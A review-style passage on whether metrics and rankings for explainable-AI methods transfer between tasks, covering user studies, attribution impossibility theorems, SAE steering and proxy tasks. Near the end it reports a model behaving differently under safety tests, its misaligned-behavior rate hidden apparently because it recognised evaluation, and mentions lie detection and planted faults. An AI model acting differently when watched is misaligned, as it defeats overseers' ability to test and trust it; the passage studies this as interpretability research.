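*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two real-world decision tasks. In one, 782 people judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they already knew more about the first task.

Participants judged 32 cases, giving one answer before seeing the model's prediction and another afterward. A control group saw no explanations. The other groups saw each feature's overall importance to the model, each feature's contribution to the current prediction, similar cases, or counterfactuals.

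The researchers wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of these goals. According to *Are Explanations Helpful?*, showing each feature's contribution achieved more of them on the reoffending task, while counterfactuals did not seem to achieve the goal for trust. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* later added a third experiment and reports that feature contributions still did better on the familiar reoffending task when the model was complex.

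Familiarity may not explain the difference, because the tasks also differed in their data and models. Researchers could isolate the effect of familiarity by teaching some participants about forests before giving everyone the same forest task. Participants' knowledge was also self-reported, and people may overestimate how much they know about crime.

A study of loan applications makes it harder to recommend feature contributions for familiar decisions in general. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people accept or reject eight applications. Counterfactuals improved accuracy over the other kinds of assistance, although people found them harder to understand. Explanations based on features brought no such improvement. Wang and Yin's finding about counterfactuals concerned trust, not accuracy, so the results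 don't directly contradict each other, but the two studies support different choices of explanation for loan officers.

Results can depend on the kind of question even within one study. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people the same facts about a causal diagram, either stated directly or told as a story. The story's clearest advantage was on one of three kinds of question, those about which variables to control for when estimating a total effect. The study used only two questions of each kind, and whether the story helped overall depended on the statistical model. The study is also only indirect evidence here, because the explanations were of causal diagrams rather than an AI's behavior.

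### Effects that did carry over

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, found much more consistent results. They recruited 900 people and analyzed responses from the 367 who passed their practice questions and other checks. Participants used written rules to recommend meals or medicines to aliens, a setting chosen so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. One rule might be that an alien wants spices if it is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny.

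Each person did three tasks with these rules: choosing a recommendation that fitted the rules, checking someone else's recommendation, and deciding whether a change in the alien's situation would affect whether a recommendation was right. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions were repeated, and the number of new concepts (combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules). They either named each concept and defined it separately or wrote it out in full wherever it was needed.

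The table shows how each change affected the time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

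New concepts slowed people down most in both domains, and repetition had no significant effect in either. The effects of the first two changes were significant only for medicines after correction for the number of tests. (The paper's text says this happened only for meals, but its table shows the opposite.)

Lage and colleagues counted 21 effects that were significant in at least one of two domains, meals and medicines, and 19 of these clearly went in the same direction in both. The 21 include differences between the three tasks, such as people taking longer on questions about a changed situation. According to the paper's tables, only eight concern the rules themselves, with four on how long people took and four on how easy they found the rules to use. All eight went in the same direction in both domains.

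Lage and colleagues report, based on graphs of their results, that complexity had similar effects on how long people took in all three tasks. They didn't test whether the effects differed, because their statistical models assumed that a change to the rules had the same effect in each task.

None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so they may have taken longer instead of making more mistakes. The study is therefore good evidence that some rules remain slower to use on another task, but it can't show whether an explanation that prevents errors on one task also prevents them on another.

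The three tasks were also closely related. Lage and colleagues think people probably began each one by working out what the rules recommended, then did any further checking. Transfer between such tasks is less surprising than transfer from predicting an AI's answer to deciding whether to follow it.

*DocXEval* found largely the same pattern of agreement between automatic metrics across different document tasks. Researchers may therefore be able to calculate one metric instead of several that give the same ranking, but this agreement is not evidence that any of the metrics predicts how well people will do.

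### From describing features to steering a model

Researchers score the interpretability of an SAE feature by how well they can predict when it is active. Steering uses the feature for a different purpose, which is to change the model's behavior. It adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model writes, so amplifying a "cake" feature, for example, makes the model write about cake.

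Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared the two measures for 90 SAEs, without human participants. They trained SAEs of five designs on three language models, at six levels of sparsity (how many features are active at once). For the steering score, a language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the original instruction and was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating on any of them lowers it sharply.

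The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. If C pairs of SAEs have the same order in both rankings, D pairs have opposite orders and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

and the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2. Across all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, so about 65% had the same order. Someone who used the interpretability score to pick the better of two SAEs for steering would be right about two times in three, compared with one in two by guessing.

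The relationship depended on the sparsity of the SAEs. Each row below covers 15 of them.

| Active features per token | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Only the result for the sparsest SAEs is statistically significant. The general decline suggests that researchers shouldn't rely on the interpretability score for SAEs with many active features, but 15 SAEs are too few to show that the relationship reverses.

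Wang and colleagues then looked for the best features for steering by amplifying each one, measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and selecting those with large changes. This at least roughly doubled the average steering score, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the language model. After this selection, τ was −0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). The researchers conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears for the most effective features.

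But the second comparison related interpretability to a different measure, the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score, rather than to the score after selection. In a made-up example, selection raises a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one's from 0.10 to 0.30. The first is better for steering both before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection. To find out whether interpretability predicts how well an SAE steers with its best features, the researchers would have to compare it with the scores after selection.

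### Testing transfer before reusing a metric

Before reusing a metric or a ranking, an evaluator should record for both tasks who the users are, what they decide, what they see, how often the model is right, and how the study measures success. Any difference could keep the metric or ranking from carrying over. The evaluator should also state what is supposed to carry over. Claiming that Grad-CAM helps people on both tasks is weaker than claiming that it is the best method on both, and neither claim implies that it helps by the same amount.

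The next step is a small study on the new task. It should compare the method that did best on the old task and at least one strong alternative with a group given no explanations and a group given uninformative ones. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, so a pilot with four groups of 30 people would cost roughly $200 at their rates. If possible, the evaluator should rerun the old task at the same time and assign people to tasks at random, to avoid the differences in recruitment and pay between Buçinca and colleagues' experiments.

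For any two methods A and B, the evaluator can then calculate how much A's advantage has changed:

change = (A − B on the new task) − (A − B on the old task)

From huskies to leaves, the difference between Grad-CAM and Saliency changes by (82.6 − 84.8) − (82.5 − 65.6) = −19.1 points. Testing this change directly is better than checking whether each method is significant on each task, since a method can be barely significant on one task and just miss significance on the other.

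Detecting a smaller change takes far more people. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points, a study needs about 280 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 points. With 30 per group, it can reliably detect only changes of about 15 points or more, so a pilot that finds no significant change is not evidence of transfer. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, and claim transfer only if the confidence interval excludes changes of that size or larger.

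With more methods, the evaluator can also report the share of pairs of methods that keep their order. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) does this for algorithms that make predictions from health data. Between 76% and 92% of pairs kept their order from one setting to another, compared with 50% by chance. Among Colin and colleagues' six methods, 5 of the 12 untied pairs (42%) kept their order from the husky task to the leaf task. Even two halves of the participants on the same task won't produce identical rankings, so the evaluator should calculate the agreement between the two halves for comparison.

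A change in the ranking matters more if choosing a method by its results on the old task makes people much less accurate on the new one. The evaluator can measure this loss by comparing the chosen method with the best method on the new task. Choosing Grad-CAM because it was best on huskies would lower accuracy on leaves by 2.4 points compared with SmoothGrad, which tied with Saliency for best there. Choosing Saliency because of its result on leaves would lower accuracy on huskies by 16.9 points. On foxes, people did 6.3 points worse with Grad-CAM than with no explanation, so the options should always include showing none. In a small study, the best score on the new task is partly luck, which makes the loss look larger than it is. The evaluator can correct for this by identifying the best method with half of the participants and measuring the loss with the other half.

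An evaluator should measure how an automatic metric relates to people's performance on each task separately, because pooling the tasks can hide a failure on one of them. Colin and colleagues' similarity measure looked useful across their three tasks combined, but it was a poor guide to choosing a method for the leaf task. If the method chosen using the metric does about as well as the best one on a new task, the evaluator can use the metric to screen similar methods for that task. Another task with different users or a different kind of decision needs its own test.

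## Why a metric that works on one task fails on another

If evaluators knew why rankings change from task to task, they could predict some failures without running a new study. Researchers have proposed several causes, but more than one can affect the same study, and few experiments separate them.

### Where the model looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues think attribution maps didn't help on the fox task because a map shows which part of an image a classifier relies on, but not which feature of that part. Their similarity measure offers some support for this explanation, but most of the evidence comes from that one task.

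If Colin and colleagues are right, explanations that show what features the classifier detects should help even where attribution maps fail. They tested only attribution methods, so they couldn't check this.

The failure may have another cause. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that covers the same experiment, reports that the researchers chose kit foxes and red foxes because the classifier confused them often enough for half of the test photos to be ones it misclassified. A classifier that confuses two animals so often may not follow any rule that people could learn from a few photos, in which case no explanation would have helped much.

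### Two models with the same attribution

An attribution can give the exact answer to one question about a model and be useless for another. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output on a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model's output is just the sum of separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its contribution were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

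Suppose three models score loan applicants by adding a contribution from income to a contribution from debts. Income runs from 0 to 10, the baseline is 0, and the applicant's income is 6. The table shows what income contributes to the score. (The numbers are made up.)

| | Income 0 | Income 5 | Income 6 | Income 7 | Attribution to income | Effect of raising income from 6 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
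| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.1 |

Any complete and linear method must give income an attribution equal to its contribution at 6 minus its contribution at 0. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, although a higher income helps the applicant with A and hurts with B. Models A and C get different attributions, although small changes in income affect both in the same way. The applicant therefore can't learn from the attribution whether earning more would help. The gradient at 6 would give the right answer for all three models.

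The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range that the question is about, as 0 does here. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave in any way inside that range and differently outside it, which ordinary neural networks are. Now suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether more income helps or hurts. Let p be the probability of being right about a model where it helps, and q the probability of being right about a model where it hurts, each for the model on which the method does worst. Then

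p + q ≤ 1

which is no better than flipping a coin. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model reacts to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

Because p and q describe the worst case, the models that people train might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested both kinds of question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance almost every time. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. However, the image tests changed one pixel at a time, and people usually use attribution maps to judge larger regions.

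The result doesn't apply to some tasks. These methods recover a linear model's behavior exactly, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. People with access to the model can also change the input and look at the output. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input does, and someone wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials would detect such an effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, without false alarms. Detecting it for ten features changed together takes about 20,000 trials.

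This helps explain why metrics don't carry over between tasks. SHAP would do perfectly on a metric that checks whether the scores add up to the output, but that result doesn't tell us what happens when an input changes. The theorem also fits the furniture study by Chen, Johnson and colleagues, where people did far better with LIME, which approximates the model near the input, than with SHAP.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring such features as a group avoids the failure. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can also rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of all the features can then be both faithful to each model and stable across models. Retraining a model can therefore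 change which features an explanation should rank highest, even if the task stays the same.

### What people already know

Chen, Feng and colleagues give a formal proof that an explanation can help people predict what a model will do, but that when people can see the model's answer, an explanation can't help them judge the right answer unless they already know something about the task.

Its proof assumes that this answer already makes the best use of everything in the model. An explanation computed from the model then adds no information about the right answer, so people need outside knowledge to spot a mistake. Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and is sorting articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this word to sports, but can't tell whether that link is correct.

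People can use two kinds of knowledge to judge a model's explanation. They may know which information is relevant, for instance that a defendant's race shouldn't affect a prediction of reoffending. Or they may know how a factor should affect the prediction, and become suspicious if a model treats more education as a sign that someone will reoffend. People who already know the answer can spot the model's mistakes without an explanation, so by this account, explanations help most with decisions when people can judge the model's reasons but can't answer the question themselves.

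A metric validated on tasks where people predict a model's output may fail on tasks where they make decisions, and one validated with experts may fail with laypeople. Chen, Feng and colleagues tested how prior knowledge affects people's judgments by asking 242 people to judge from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone saw an invented model's prediction and which of the two features it had supposedly relied on. For 106 people, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B", so these participants couldn't use what they knew about income. They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the others.

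The researchers expected people to believe that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. Participants who held these beliefs agreed with 90.7% of one set of predictions when the explanation highlighted education, and with 83.6% of equivalent predictions when it highlighted age (p = 0.017).

The study measured agreement, not accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't directly test their theorems. It does show that guessing what participants know is risky, since only 70 of the 136 people who saw the real feature names held the expected beliefs.

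Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 user studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* to look for the cause of contradictory results. They blame poorly described tasks and too little testing with the intended users, and recommend that studies report what participants know about the subject, data analysis and AI. For example, they conclude that people who know a subject well rely less on explanations of single predictions and more on descriptions of the whole model. But the studies differ in many other ways, so the survey can't show that differences in knowledge caused the contradictions.

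### Too little room to improve

A real difference between two explanation methods can be harder to detect on an easy task. Suppose one method corrects half of the mistakes that people make without explanations, and another corrects a quarter. If people start at 60% accuracy, they reach 80% with the first method and 70% with the second. If they start at 92%, they reach 96% and 94%. A study needs about six times as many answers to detect the smaller difference. A metric that correctly ranked the two methods could therefore seem to fail on the easier task, even though each method corrected the same share of mistakes on both tasks.

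The study of otters and beavers had this problem, and in the biopsy example some payoffs left no room at all.

But a lack of room to improve can only shrink the differences between methods, not reverse them, so it doesn't fully explain Colin and colleagues' results. On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM corrected 54% of the mistakes that people made without explanations, and Saliency corrected 10%. If both had corrected the same shares on leaves, Grad-CAM would have led by 11 points, but it came out 2 points behind. On foxes, people had plenty of room to improve, but no method helped.

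### Explanations that people would otherwise skip

Someone who has to predict a model's answer has a strong reason to study its explanations, which may be the best evidence available, but someone making a decision can look at the model's recommendation and skip the explanation. A proxy task such as prediction could therefore show that people can use an explanation even if they would ignore it when making a decision.

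Many people may barely read explanations, which could be why Buçinca and colleagues got different results when people predicted the AI's output and when they made decisions. The few think-aloud interviews in that study also suggest this. Alufaisan and colleagues found that explanations didn't significantly change how long people took to decide, as one would expect if many people barely read them. Chen, Feng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that interfaces designed to make people think can reduce over-reliance.

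All of this evidence is indirect. A better test would randomly assign some people to answer a question about each explanation before they make their decision. If inattention is the cause, their results should move closer to those from the proxy task.

### Choosing a model by the wrong measure

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, studied how much is lost by optimizing the wrong measure of interpretability. They trained 500 decision trees on each of three datasets and 250 neural networks on a fourth. They then fitted small trees to imitate each neural network near particular inputs.

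One study compared four measures of a decision tree: the number of nodes, the average number of steps to an answer, the average number of different features used along the way, and the number of different features in the whole tree. These measures can conflict, because a tree that tests only age, five times in a row, takes many steps but uses one feature.

The researchers treated one measure as the truth, picked the best model according to another, and found that it sometimes ranked very low on the true measure. They could find a better model by calculating the true measure on only a few inputs than by calculating the wrong one on 1,000, although they needed more inputs for the neural networks than for the trees.

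A small number of measurements from people would be less reliable than this simulation suggests, because people's response times vary a lot, while a computer counts the steps in a tree without error. In a pilot study, 33 crowd workers averaged 31.6 seconds per question with one tree, and 24 averaged 30.9 seconds with another that had longer paths. The difference was well within the margin of error. The researchers estimated that a full search with crowd workers would cost about $1,000.

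In one study, small groups of machine learning researchers worked out what a decision tree would answer for given inputs. After each round, an algorithm used their response times to choose the next tree. Over ten rounds, the researchers got faster by more than practice seemed to explain. The algorithm settled on a tree with few nodes and short paths for mushroom data, but on a tree with few features for census data.

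The best measure may therefore depend on the data even when people do the same task. But the researchers ran only one search per dataset, with nine people for the mushroom data and seven for the census data, and the differences were not statistically significant. The evidence from simulations that choosing the wrong measure can lead to poor results is stronger than the evidence from people about which measure is right.

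### Can success on a proxy task generalize?

Researchers disagree about what to do when a metric may not carry over. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by its success on well-chosen proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a goal nobody can test yet, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during safety tests.

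Their best argument is their own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they worked on for much of 2024. They found designs that reproduced activations more accurately, but couldn't tell how useful a given improvement was. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false, and they made SAE research a lower priority.

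Another example comes from Anthropic's tests of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

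Nanda and colleagues recognize that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits to lying might do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception. They recommend asking whether success on the proxy task would be evidence of progress toward the goal, and testing methods on different kinds of data. They also caution that very small models and models with planted faults may have quirks that don't generalize.

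Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that passing a proxy task isn't enough to show that a method will work for the real goal, because a method can pass the task for a reason that doesn't apply to that goal. Success generalizes only if it rules out other accounts of the model that would also pass the proxy task but fail at the goal.

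A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a model's activations represent how positive a text is (s) and how much it is about sports (t), and an SAE finds these two features:

h₁ = s + t, h₂ = s − t

A classifier can recover s exactly, as (h₁ + h₂) / 2, so the features pass a test of whether they can detect positive texts. But h₁ doesn't represent positivity alone. Increasing it by 2 raises both s and t by 1, so using it to make a text more positive also adds sports. A steering test reveals this mixing, which the classification test misses.

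Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that classification requires the least certainty about what each feature represents, steering requires more, and editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the most. This may be one reason SAEs with high interpretability scores were often no better for steering. They also think one could have predicted from theory that SAE classifiers would fail on new data, because the training data didn't determine which features would generalize.

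So far, the SAE case favors Nanda and colleagues, because experiments revealed the failure before theory explained it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues' standard is also hard to meet. They acknowledge that the strongest kind of causal evidence is exceptionally difficult to get, and nobody can list every possible account of a large language model. But passing more proxy tasks doesn't help if the same wrong account would pass all of them, and the researcher's sense of what counts as progress may not reveal the problem.

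The two approaches are compatible if researchers choose proxy tasks on which the most likely accounts predict different results, such as a task that uses the photo of a husky on a pale beach.
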